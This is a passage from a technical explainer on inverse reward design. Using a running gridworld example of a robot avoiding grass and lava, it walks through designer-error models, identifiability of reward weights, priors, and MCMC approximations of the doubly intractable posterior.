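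Psychologists call this the *duplicates problem*, and Bobu and colleagues tested whether people behave as the Boltzmann formula predicts. They asked 80 people online to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 percent chose the left. Other participants saw the same left path and three similar ones on the right. The formula predicted that 23 percent would choose the left, but 41 percent did. People seem to have treated the three right-hand paths as more or less one option. Bobu and colleagues propose a rule that gives a path less weight the more similar paths it has. A designer choosing between reward functions may not think like someone choosing between paths, but the same correction would make sense for Alice. If the robot counted each route once, its posterior would stay at 89 percent despite the extra proxies.

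A worse error is to include options that the designer never considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more. Similarly, if Alice never thought of any grass weight except −4, all her options lead to route B, and the robot should stay at 50 percent. If it wrongly assumes that she considered −1 and rejected it, it moves to 89 percent.

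Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of this error, using demonstrations in gridworlds with lava. Usually the mistake was too small to change the robot's behaviour, and the median loss was zero. The largest losses came when the robot's list of options only partly overlapped with the person's, and the best option was only on the robot's list. The person then picked the best option on their own list, and the robot could infer that they had rejected a better one. In the most extreme case, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

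Automated reward design removes some of this guesswork. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a run in which the Eureka system wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. Eureka trained an agent on each function and kept the best one, whose agent succeeded 89 percent of the time. The agent trained on the worst function never succeeded. An agent given the winning reward could look up the seven rejected ones and their results, a more complete record than human designers usually leave, so its sum for that round would have eight known terms.

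### Random mistakes and shared ones

The likelihood allows for mistakes by the designer, but the probability that she writes a bad proxy depends only on how much true reward it loses. Two proxies that lose the same amount are equally likely, whatever the reason for the loss, and making one mistake doesn't make her more likely to make a similar one later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they plan to study designers with systematic biases and test the models on people.

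Booth and colleagues have since collected some relevant evidence by asking 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to write a reward for the hunger-and-thirst grid. The reward had four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The goal was for the agent to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, wherever the food and water were.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47 percent did when the two were in opposite corners. So at least 11 of the 30 people wrote a reward that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hardest. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, because it shows that even a trained designer's reward can be reliable in some layouts and wrong in others.

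Their recordings of how people chose the numbers give less support to the error model. Most participants (83 percent) ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. An agent adds up reward over time, so the best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

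This error is systematic because many designers make it for the same reason, and it predictably pushes them towards rewarding the agent for lingering in a fairly good state. The likelihood can't represent this error, so when a reward makes the agent drink for ever in training, the agent infers that the designer probably likes drinking. If the habit were known, the agent could do better with a likelihood in which designers judge single states instead of totals.

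Adjusting β can't reliably fix the problem either. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with consistent biases and fitted β to their behaviour. Fitting β helped when the people were shortsighted, because their choices looked much like those of a less careful person, but not when they were too optimistic about how their actions would turn out. A lower β makes the agent less confident in what it has inferred, but gives it no information about which way the designer's mistakes tend to go.

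Automated designers also make systematic errors. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 humanoid agents trained on rewards written by AI models. Nine earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Two hand-written controllers that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned a similar amount, so the fault lay in the benchmark and not in any one run.

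How much an imperfect error model matters is partly a mathematical question. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied it for agents that infer a reward from demonstrated actions. They prove that a tiny difference between how people really act and how the agent thinks they act can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction is adversarial, because it changes people's behaviour at exactly the actions the agent happens to observe. Under a further condition, they prove a more reassuring result:

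average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person.

The second error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number c measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak as the reward weights change. If c is reasonably large, improving the model of the person steadily lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be.

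The inverse reward design likelihood has a similar mathematical form, but this guarantee is useless for Alice's lava weight. Her likelihood does not vary with that weight, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. A better model of her mistakes could improve what the robot infers about grass, but it would not change what the robot infers about lava.

### Writing a separate reward for each environment

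If mistakes are independent, an agent can learn more by combining several proxies. Ratner and colleagues used this to change how people write rewards. Designers normally adjust a single reward until it works in every training environment, and they often find that a change that fixes one environment breaks another. In *independent* reward design, they write a separate reward for each environment, and the agent combines them:

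P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N, M̃₁, …, M̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N).

Each factor is the likelihood from above, with its own normalising constant. The proxies don't have to agree, because each one is evidence only about the behaviour that suits its own environment. On Alice's map, the evidence favours a grass weight of −4 by about 8 to 1. If she independently wrote another such proxy for a second map with the same layout, the combined odds would be 68 to 1 and the posterior would rise to 98.5 percent.

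Ratner and colleagues compared this with the usual *joint* method in two main studies, with participants recruited online. In the first, 30 people used sliders to set the weights of different terrains in five gridworlds. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone used both methods. The researchers chose the true reward themselves so that they would have a known one to compare against. They showed participants the trajectory it produced and asked them to find weights that reproduced it.

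The researchers recorded how long people took and how easy they found each method. They also measured *regret*, which is how much less true reward a robot earns in new environments than the best possible. They measured gridworld regret on 100 new maps. Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret, and people rated it 84.6 percent higher for ease of use. In the gridworld study, the average ease rating rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

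This comparison mixes two changes, because the independent method both splits up the task and treats the written rewards as evidence. Ratner and colleagues therefore also treated each participant's single joint reward as evidence, using the same likelihood. In the gridworld study, this reduced the joint method's regret. That result supports the likelihood more directly, because the written rewards were the same and only their interpretation changed. Independent design still had significantly lower regret in both studies, so splitting up the task also helped.

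They ran three more gridworld studies, with 80 participants each, to find out when the method works best. On average it took 25.7 percent less time and led to 43.6 percent less regret, a smaller advantage than in the main studies. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five the designer had to set every weight in every environment. The method saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although its regret was lower overall.

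One of these studies measured how many reward functions would produce the desired trajectory in each environment. When many would, people finished sooner than when few would, but the resulting robot did worse on new maps. The likelihood explains the robot's worse performance. If almost any proxy gives the right route, the one the designer writes is weak evidence of what she wants. It is stronger evidence when only a few proxies work, because she is unlikely to have found one of them by accident.

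These studies are good evidence that people find the divided task easier and that the likelihood can combine their answers usefully. They are a weaker test of the random-error assumption, because participants could see the trajectory they were supposed to produce. They never had to decide what good behaviour looked like, which removed an important source of shared mistakes. Ratner and colleagues showed the trajectory deliberately, so that everyone would interpret the task the same way, and they leave trying the method without it to future work.

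The product formula is also more vulnerable to shared mistakes than inference from a single proxy. Suppose Alice has ten maps like her first one, and she copies a grass weight of −4 from an old project into the reward for each. The robot multiplies together ten odds of 8 to 1 and concludes, at odds of more than a billion to one, that she wants it off the grass, even though all ten weights come from a single decision.

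## What one proxy can and cannot reveal

Alice's proxy changed what the robot believes about grass and left its beliefs about lava alone. To see why, and to find what else one proxy leaves alone, we can rewrite the likelihood. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the score of the proxy she wrote gives

P(w̃ | w, M̃) = 1 / Σ exp(β w·[φ̃(w̃′) − φ̃(w̃)]),

where the sum again runs over every proxy w̃′ she could have written. The candidate true weights w now appear only next to *differences* between the behaviour her proxy produces and the behaviour another proxy would have produced.

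The small map with routes A and B has only one such difference. Route A has four fewer squares of dirt than route B and two more of grass, so the likelihood depends on a single number, 2g − 4d, where g and d are the true weights of grass and dirt. The example fixed d at −1. If the robot had to learn d as well, it could not tell a designer with d = −1 and g = −4 from one with d = −3 and g = −8, because route A is four points worse than route B for both. The proxy is evidence that one square of grass is worse than two squares of dirt, but it doesn't determine either weight.

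### Features that never vary

No route on the training map crosses lava, so every difference in lava is zero and the lava weight keeps its prior.

A proxy can reveal nothing about a feature even if that feature is present in training, as happened with the bonus for reaching the target. The robot would also learn nothing about lava from a pool in a corner of the map if none of the proxies the designer could have written would send it there. Larian, Lin and colleagues encountered a similar problem in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). Their simulated learner had to infer a reward in gridworlds with lava, partly from comparisons between pairs of routes. Many comparisons were uninformative because two routes picked at random rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

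Statisticians face the same situation with missing data. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, uses an HIV survey of 787 people, with 699 negative results, 52 positive results and 36 missing ones. If an analyst starts out believing that every possible share of positives among the missing results is equally likely, no amount of data of this kind will change that belief. The share of positives in the sample could be anywhere from 6.6 to 11.2 percent, and testing more people would not narrow that range if results kept going missing at the same rate.

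Under Gustafson's general rule, the data can't change the probabilities of the hidden quantity *given* the quantities they do reveal, but they can still inform us about it indirectly if the prior connects the two. Suppose the robot believes that designers who hate grass tend to hate lava too. It gives a lava weight of −10 a 60 percent chance if the grass weight is −4, and a 20 percent chance if the grass weight is −1. With both grass weights equally likely at first, the overall probability of −10 for lava is 40 percent. Alice's proxy raises the probability of −4 for grass to 89 percent, which raises the probability of −10 for lava to 56 percent solely through the connection in the prior.

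A prior can also contain unintended connections between weights. Researchers often limit the length of the weight vector, as Larian and colleagues do, to keep the set of candidates bounded. A large penalty for grass then leaves less room for a large penalty for lava, so a robot with this prior would lower its estimate of the lava penalty on learning that Alice dislikes grass.

Even a prior that looks neutral affects how the robot plans. If the robot thinks the lava weight could be anything from −9 to 9, its average estimate is zero, the same weight Alice gave lava by leaving it out. A robot that planned with its average estimates would therefore treat lava exactly as the literal robot does. The inference helps only if the robot also uses the spread of its beliefs.

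Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the prior must also include something close to the true reward. In their example, a robot receives terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of those three numbers would express what the designer wants, so no proxy could lead the robot to the true reward.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose the robot detects grass with two sensors, a camera that registers green and a wheel sensor that registers soft ground. On the training map, every square of grass triggers both and dirt triggers neither. If the true weights are c for green and s for soft, the two squares of grass on route A contribute

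2c + 2s = 2(c + s),

so the likelihood depends only on the sum c + s.

Alice happens to write −4 for green and 0 for soft. Now the robot moves to a map with mud, which is soft but brown. These candidates all have the same likelihood, and they disagree about mud:

| Weight for green | Weight for soft | Each square of grass | Each square of mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
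| 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | −7 | −4 | −7 |

The literal robot uses the first row and drives through the mud freely. An agent using inverse reward design treats the other rows as equally good explanations of Alice's proxy.

The robot learns something about each weight here, unlike with lava. If its priors for the two weights are independent bell curves of equal width centred on zero, and it becomes certain that the weights sum to −4, its estimate for each becomes −2 and its uncertainty about each falls by about 30 percent. It could then work out either weight from the other.

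Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this structure to model reward hacking. Two sensors give matching readings for every square in training, but on the later map one registers lava as the target and the other as grass. The proxy may put its weight on the wrong sensor.

The same thing happens to features that occur in a fixed ratio. Suppose a robot steering north on gravel goes north nine times in ten and slides east otherwise. Training can reveal only the average value of a step. A designer who gives −1 to both outcomes looks the same as one who gives 0 to going north and −10 to sliding, since both average −1. After rain, when the robot slides half the time, the first designer's average is still −1 but the second's is −5. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove an extreme version of this. If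 rewards can depend on where a step ends and the data reveal only such averages, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can have any average value for every action whose probabilities have changed.

### Adding a constant to every behaviour

According to Proposition 1 of the 2017 paper, the posterior stays the same if we add the same vector φ₀ to the features of every training trajectory, as a sensor with a fixed offset would.

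First, the agent's behaviour does not change. Under a proxy w̃, the score of each trajectory becomes

exp(w̃·[φ(ξ) + φ₀]) = exp(w̃·φ₀) × exp(w̃·φ(ξ)).

The extra factor is the same for every trajectory, so it cancels when we turn the scores into probabilities. The agent therefore follows each trajectory as often as before, and every proxy's feature expectations shift from φ̃ to φ̃ + φ₀.

Second, the likelihood of the proxy becomes

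exp(β w·φ₀) exp(β w·φ̃(w̃)) / Σ exp(β w·φ₀) exp(β w·φ̃(w̃′)).

The factor exp(β w·φ₀) does not depend on the proxy, so it can be taken out of the sum in the denominator and cancelled with the same factor in the numerator. The likelihood is therefore unchanged for every candidate w. The prior does not depend on the training features, so the posterior is unchanged too.

The offset has to be the same for each *trajectory*. A fixed offset per square meets this condition if every run lasts the same number of steps, as in the 2017 paper's model, but not if we count only the squares on each route. Route A has three squares and route B has five. A faulty sensor that added one unit of grass per square would report five units on both routes, and the robot could no longer learn anything about grass.

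Some features vary from step to step but add up to the same total on every route from a given start to a given target. One example is a feature that counts +1 for every step towards the target and −1 for every step away. The robot can't learn this feature's weight, because the total is the same whichever route it takes. Such rewards are a form of *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus or penalty at each step for the change in a quantity that depends on the agent's position. The ambiguity is harmless as long as all later routes also share a start and an end, but it causes problems for cautious planning, which compares totals from different candidate rewards.

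*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a corresponding theorem for agents that learn from demonstrations. In a fixed environment, demonstrations identify the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in places the demonstrator never visits. Alice's robot faces both ambiguities, although it learns from a written reward.

### Are rewards with the same behaviour equally likely?

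Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the agent should treat two rewards as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in training, whichever of them the designer wrote. This is exactly right for the lava weights, but only partly right as a general statement about the likelihood.

The part about which one she wrote is exact, because two proxies with the same feature expectations give the same posterior.

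The part about the candidates is usually an approximation. Two candidates have the same likelihood whichever proxy Alice writes only if their values differ by the same constant for every behaviour her proxies could produce. Agreeing on which behaviour is best is not enough.

On Alice's map, every grass weight below −2 makes route B the better route. The likelihoods of her proxy, with β = 1 and the same six proxies available, are nevertheless different:

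| True grass weight | How much worse route A is | Chance that Alice writes a proxy leading to A | Likelihood of her actual proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 0.2 | 45% | 0.183 |
| −3 | 2 | 12% | 0.294 |
| −4 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.327 |
| −10 | 16 | about 1 in 9 million | 0.333 |

The statement is nearly true of the weights −4 and −10, whose likelihoods differ by less than 2 percent, but it describes −2.1 poorly, because the likelihood of −2.1 is little more than half that of −10. On this map the gap can't exceed a factor of two, because half of the proxies lead to route B. If only one proxy in a thousand produced the behaviour that Alice's did, a candidate that rewarded that behaviour much more than the alternatives could have up to a thousand times the likelihood of one that rewarded it only slightly more.

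Larger weights gain likelihood because they make mistakes worse. Under this likelihood, the fact that Alice got it right is evidence that she cared a lot. Doubling the weights is equivalent to doubling β, so the robot can't tell a designer with strong preferences from a careful one.

The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the grass weight becomes more negative, approaching one third, and only the prior limits how negative the estimate becomes. If every grass weight from −10 to 0 is equally likely under the prior, the robot's average estimate after seeing the proxy is about −6. Widening the prior's range to −100 to 0 moves the average to about −51, even though the proxy is the same.

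The same problem affects logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, when the inputs predict the outcomes perfectly, a condition called *separation*. In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) recommend a prior that keeps the coefficients within a reasonable range, because realistic effects seldom shift the log-odds of an outcome by more than 5, which is enough to move a probability from 1 percent to 50 percent.

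On Alice's map, the corresponding quantity is β times the gap in true reward between the two routes. When this product is 5, she would choose a proxy for the wrong route about once in 150 attempts. A prior that makes larger values rare therefore amounts to assuming that designers usually make mistakes at least that often, which is easier to judge than whether −10 is a sensible weight for grass.

The tails of the prior matter too. Gelman and colleagues chose the Cauchy distribution, which allows occasional very large coefficients. However, *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) proves that with independent Cauchy priors, the posterior has no average under complete separation, and suggests priors with lighter tails, such as the normal distribution. An agent that plans with average weights would have the same problem with lava if it used a Cauchy prior,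 because its posterior for an unseen feature is just its prior, and a Cauchy distribution has no average.

### One proxy does not rank the alternatives

The robot learns from Alice's proxy which behaviour is best in training. With only two routes, this gives the full ranking, but most environments offer more options, and knowing the best one doesn't show how the others rank. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) explain this problem in *Active Inverse Reward Design* with a different Alice, who is designing an assistant that books flights.

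Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 more to avoid a layover and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. The best flight in training is a $7 nonstop. She first writes a reward that only penalises price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight. She notices that the $7 flight is better because it is nonstop, so she adds a penalty for stops, and the assistant picks the right one. She doesn't realise that she has also forgotten to penalise overnight flights, so on the next set of flights, the assistant buys an overnight ticket because it is cheaper.

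Unlike the lava, overnight flights were present in training. Treating the reward as evidence still doesn't solve the problem, because her final reward shows only that the $7 flight beats the rest. Suppose that as many of the rewards she could have written would lead to the $6 overnight flight as to the $8 daytime one. Then a candidate that makes the overnight flight 5 points worse than the best flight and the daytime flight 6 points worse has the same likelihood as a candidate with those numbers swapped. This is because the sum in the likelihood contains the same terms in a different order.

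Mindermann and colleagues therefore ask the designer a series of smaller questions. Each question offers a short list of rewards, the designer picks the best, and the assistant updates its beliefs using the same likelihood, with only the listed rewards in the sum. One question might offer two rewards that give no weight to stops. The assistant would buy the $6 overnight flight under the first and the $8 daytime flight under the second. Alice picks the second, and the assistant learns that she minds flying overnight more than paying the extra $2. Neither flight is the best available, so she would not have had to compare them while writing a single reward.

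If a designer who never makes mistakes picks the best of ten rewards, there are ten possible answers. Asking the same designer to compare enough pairs can reveal how all ten rank, and there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested this with simulated designers in two settings. In the first, the agent chose one of 100 flights, each with 20 random features. In the second, it moved around a 10×10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, including "hot" ones to approach and "cold" ones to avoid. The features were its distances to the objects. After the agent learned in one training environment, the researchers measured its regret in 100 new ones. Its prior gave equal probability to a large random sample of rewards with weights between −9 and 9.

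One experiment compared choosing from short, random lists of rewards with the full choice that ordinary inverse reward design assumes, in this case from 10,000 rewards. The full choice was more informative at first, and larger lists generally did better on the first question. But after as few as five answers, the short lists led to lower regret, even though the researchers repeated the full choice 20 times and a designer would normally make it once. Repeating it mostly confirms the best behaviour, which the agent has largely worked out by then. Selecting questions by their expected information, instead of at random, reduced regret substantially further.

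Another experiment shows the risk of a wrong prior. The true reward included hundreds of interactions between pairs of features, but the designer still answered questions about simple weighted sums. An agent that allowed for interactions could infer them from these answers, while one that wrongly assumed a weighted sum became confident in its conclusions and had high regret in new environments.

The simulated designers drew their answers from the same likelihood that the agent used, with β also set to 0.5. The results therefore measure how informative the questions are if people behave as the model assumes. They don't show that real designers would answer this way. The comparison of list sizes also assumes that a long list is as easy to judge as a short one. Mindermann and colleagues planned to study real users, and they acknowledge that their questions can't reveal the weight of a feature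 missing from training. The robot would learn more about grass from further questions on Alice's original map, but it would learn nothing about lava, because that map has none.

### When the ambiguity matters

A reward is *partially identifiable* if several candidates fit the data equally well even with unlimited data. This ambiguity doesn't always need fixing. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that a wrong account of someone's motives can be good enough for an agent that only has to imitate them, but not for one that has to understand their preferences.

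Skalse and colleagues give a precise test for when this is a problem. They group all possible rewards so that the data can't distinguish between rewards in the same group, and call this grouping the *invariance partition* of the data source. They then group the rewards again by the decision they lead to in the task. The ambiguity is harmless if every group from the data fits inside a group from the task. Alice's three lava weights are in the same group for the data. They lead to the same route on a new map without lava, so the robot doesn't need to tell them apart there, but they lead to different routes on a map with a lava shortcut.

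One of their results is that comparisons by a person who makes random mistakes can reveal more than comparisons by someone who makes none. A perfect judge's choices show only which of two routes is better, while a Boltzmann-rational judge's error rate also shows by how much. Alice would write a proxy for the wrong route 1.8 percent of the time if her grass weight were −4 and almost never if it were −10, so an enormous number of independent attempts would distinguish the two weights, but a single proxy barely does. The result also requires the mistakes to follow the assumed formula exactly, with a known β.

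The test that Skalse and colleagues propose has only two outcomes. A single candidate that leads to a different decision is enough to fail it, even if the decision costs almost nothing. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the cost instead. Their *feasible set* contains every reward that is consistent with the feedback. An *application* consists of the options the agent can choose from and a loss for each option under each possible reward. The agent should choose the option whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest, and they call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the application:

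I = min over options x of [max over feasible rewards r of L(r, x)].

They work out in detail how to estimate how much better one way of behaving is than another. If the feasible rewards put the difference anywhere between m and M, the best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the largest possible error is (M − m)/2. They also give an algorithm that approximates these values as closely as desired, using data and computation that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

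In their example, a person values three kinds of object on a road, and the agent has to estimate how much that person prefers always steering right to always steering left. Six pieces of feedback narrowed the difference to between −0.62 and 1.02, so the agent still could not tell which was better. The midpoint of that range, 0.20, could be wrong by at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. An agent that picked an arbitrary feasible reward and trusted it could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

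We can apply the same calculation to Alice's robot on a map where it can go around on eight squares of dirt or take a shortcut across three of dirt and two of lava:

| True lava weight | Across the lava | Round on dirt | Advantage of the lava route |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | 13 | −8 | +21 |
| −1 | −5 | −8 | +3 |
| −10 | −23 | −8 | −15 |

The best estimate of the advantage is +3, with an error of up to 18. If the robot has to choose one route, its loss is the reward it misses by not taking the better one. Going round on dirt could cost it 21 points, and crossing the lava could cost it 15, so the rule sends it across the lava. (If it can choose at random, it should cross 58 percent of the time, which limits the expected loss to 8.75.)

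This happens because the rule protects against missing a large benefit as well as against harm, and the +8 candidate makes the possible benefit very large. Without that candidate, going round on dirt could lose at most 3 points and would be the better choice. Training provides no evidence about whether +8 belongs on the list. Alice's robot needs a reasonable set of candidates as well as a rule for handling uncertainty, and the candidates matter more here.

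The other way to reduce the ambiguity is to train in more environments. Larian and colleagues prove that a second environment can reduce ambiguity that even unlimited feedback from the first would leave, if it allows differences between behaviours that the first does not. Their algorithm picks environments whose differences complement each other. In the lava gridworlds, it typically needed five or six of the 50 layouts when teaching by demonstration, and the resulting rewards had almost no regret on held-out layouts. The teacher in these experiments already had the true reward, which a real designer could not supply.

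Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the learner choose the environments for its demonstrations. It first collects demonstrations in every available environment, then requests more wherever they would teach it the most. This required up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. Their guarantee covers the available environments. For any other environment, it includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove. For example, a learner with a hundred maps of only grass and dirt couldn't learn the reward for lava.

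## Computing the posterior

Alice had only six proxies to choose from, but most designers have far more. If a reward has 20 weights and each can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible proxies, and the normalising constant Z̃(w) has a term for each one.

### Why the posterior is doubly intractable

The usual tool for a posterior with too many candidates to list is *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). The agent moves at random from candidate to candidate, following a rule that makes it spend time at each one in proportion to its posterior probability. In the best-known version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the agent is at a candidate w, proposes another candidate w′ and calculates

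a = [P(w′) / P(w)] × [exp(β w′·φ̃) / exp(β w·φ̃)] × [Z̃(w) / Z̃(w′)].

The sampler moves to w′ if a is at least 1, and otherwise moves with probability a. This form assumes that a proposal from w to w′ is as likely as the reverse. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels in a, but Z̃ remains because it differs between the two candidates.

Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay called such posteriors "doubly intractable" in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2006). MCMC is exact only after infinitely many steps, and each step here also requires a normalizing constant that nobody can compute.

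Inverse reward design adds a further difficulty, because the agent has to solve a planning problem for each term in Z̃(w). On a 10×10 grid with four moves and 20 time steps, the standard method works backwards from the last step and makes 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 updates per term. If the agent learns by trial and error instead, a single term could take a whole training run. By contrast, one of Murray and colleagues' test cases is a physics model of 300 magnets on a grid, each pointing up or down. Its constant has 2³⁰⁰ terms, but each is easy to calculate.

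### Simulating the designer

The *exchange algorithm* of Murray and colleagues avoids the constants by generating imaginary data. Applied to inverse reward design, each step would go as follows:

1. Propose a new candidate w′.
2. Simulate a designer who wants w′, and note which proxy u she writes.
3. Calculate a as before, but replace Z̃(w) / Z̃(w′) with exp(β w·φ̃(u)) / exp(β w′·φ̃(u)).
4. Move to w′ with probability a, or with certainty if a is at least 1.

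The replacement is a single-sample estimate of the ratio of constants, so it can be far off at any given step. Murray and colleagues prove that the chain still converges to the exact posterior.

We can check this on Alice's map, with β = 1 and a robot choosing between grass weights of −1 and −4. Her real proxy leads to route B, which earns −5 under both weights, so only the simulated proxy affects whether the robot accepts a move. A move from −1 to −4 always succeeds. For a move from −4 to −1, the robot simulates a designer who hardly minds grass, and 88 percent of the time she writes a proxy that leads to route A. When she does, the robot almost always stays at −4. Overall, it accepts this move about 12 percent of the time, so it spends 89 percent of its time at −4, which matches the exact calculation.

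Simulating the designer is the difficult part. *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) describes the algorithm as suited to models that we can generate data from but whose likelihood we can't evaluate. The data must be an exact draw, and *Evidence and Bayes factor estimation for Gibbs random fields* (2013) identifies this requirement as the main practical obstacle. The usual substitute is the last state of a long MCMC run.

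A robot that plans perfectly can make an exact draw by trial and error. It picks a proxy at random, plans with it, and keeps it with a probability that depends on how far the resulting behaviour falls short of the best under w′. On Alice's map, the robot would keep about half of these proxies when the simulated designer has a grass weight of −4. But if only one proxy in a thousand led to good behaviour, the robot would have to solve roughly a thousand planning problems for every step of the chain.

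### Storing what each proxy does

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simpler approximation. The behaviour a proxy produces in training doesn't depend on what the designer really wants, so the agent can work it out once and use it for every candidate:

1. Draw N proxies at random from those the designer could have written.
2. Plan with each one in the training environment, and store its feature expectations φᵢ.
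3. Plan with the proxy the designer actually wrote, and store φ̃.
4. For each candidate w, estimate the normalising constant by adding up exp(β w·φᵢ) over the N stored behaviours.
5. Divide exp(β w·φ̃) by this estimate, multiply by the prior, and rescale the results to add up to one.

Inverse Reward Design sums over N proxies instead of all of them. The idea comes from approximate Bayesian computation, a family of methods that use simulated data when a likelihood is too hard to calculate. The sum over N proxies is much smaller than the full sum, but this doesn't matter if the ratio between the two is the same for every candidate, because the ratio then cancels in the last step.

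The distribution the agent draws the proxies from matters, as Alice's list of options did. Suppose Alice's robot fixes the dirt weight at −1 and draws grass weights evenly between −10 and 0. Then 80 percent of its proxies lead to route B, compared with half in the original example. With a large sample, its posterior probability for −4 over −1 is 74 percent instead of 89. If it draws the grass weights between −100 and 0, that probability falls to 53 percent, so the range has to reflect what Alice might plausibly have written.

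A random sample can also miss important behaviour. If one proxy in a thousand produces some excellent route, a sample of 100 proxies has a 90 percent chance of missing it. Every candidate uses the same stored sample, so running the chain longer won't correct the error. Murray and colleagues warn that substituting approximate constants into MCMC makes the chain converge to the wrong distribution, which can cause problems in practice.

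### Adding the candidate's own best behaviour

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the estimate worked better if they added one more term for each candidate. The agent plans in the training environment as if the candidate w were its reward, and gets the feature expectations φ_w. The estimate becomes

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φᵢ).

Suppose Alice's robot samples only two of her six proxies, drawing each at random. The exact posterior probability of a grass weight of −4 is 89 percent.

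| Routes of the two sampled proxies | Chance of this sample | Estimate without the extra term | Estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both B | 25% | 50% | 76% |
| One A, one B | 50% | 89% | 89% |
| Both A | 25% | 99.8% | 96% |

When both sampled proxies lead to route A, the robot calculates that a designer with a grass weight of −4 would write Alice's proxy with "probability" 27. The extra term prevents this because an optimal agent given w as its reward earns at least as much, measured by w, as it would under any proxy. The term is therefore at least as large as the numerator, and the estimated likelihood can't exceed one. This bound holds only approximately with the 2017 paper's noisier agent model, because that agent sometimes takes a worse route even when its reward is w.

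The robot could also keep the likelihood below one by adding the proxy that Alice actually wrote, which would need no further planning. But if both sampled proxies lead to route B, the sum would still leave out route A and the estimate would stay at 50 percent. Planning with the candidate finds route A, the better route. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), suggests a similar explanation: the largest term in a sum of exponentials often approximates the whole sum reasonably well, and φ_w supplies the largest term.

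The formula above is from the dissertation. The 2017 conference proceedings print the added term as exp(w·φ_w), without β, and another version of the paper prints it as w·φ_w, without the exponential. That last version must be a misprint, because for a grass weight of −4 on Alice's map it would add −5 to a sum of small positive numbers and make the probability negative. The proceedings version is correct only when β = 1. At β = 5, the added term would be exp(−5) and the other terms at most exp(−25), so the added term would dominate the sum.

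The extra term can mislead the agent if the designer could not have written any reward that produces the candidate's best behaviour. Suppose the robot can sense grass, but the form in which Alice enters her reward has no field for it. All her proxies then lead to route A, so her choice carries no information about grass, and the robot should keep the probability of a grass weight of −4 at 50 percent. With the extra term and two sampled proxies, it would instead lower that probability to 5 percent, as if Alice had rejected the dirt path. The error shrinks as the sample grows, and with 1,000 proxies the probability is 49 percent.

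The addition also makes the calculation more expensive. With N sampled proxies and K candidates, the agent has to solve this many planning problems:

| Method | Planning problems | With N = 1,000 and K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan again for every term | K × N + 1 | 10,000,001 |
| Store the behaviours | N + 1 | 1,001 |
| Store them and add each candidate's best | N + K + 1 | 11,001 |

Each row includes one extra problem for the designer's own proxy. If the agent uses MCMC, K counts every distinct candidate it proposes, including those it rejects. With the same amount of computation as the last row, the agent could store 11,000 sampled proxies and leave out the extra term. That would be better on Alice's map, because half of all proxies lead to each route. If only one proxy in a million produced good behaviour, planning with each candidate would usually find good behaviour that 11,000 random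 draws would miss.

The 2017 paper also has an approximation that sums over trajectories instead of proxies, which brings the calculation close to inverse reinforcement learning.

### A million candidates without planning

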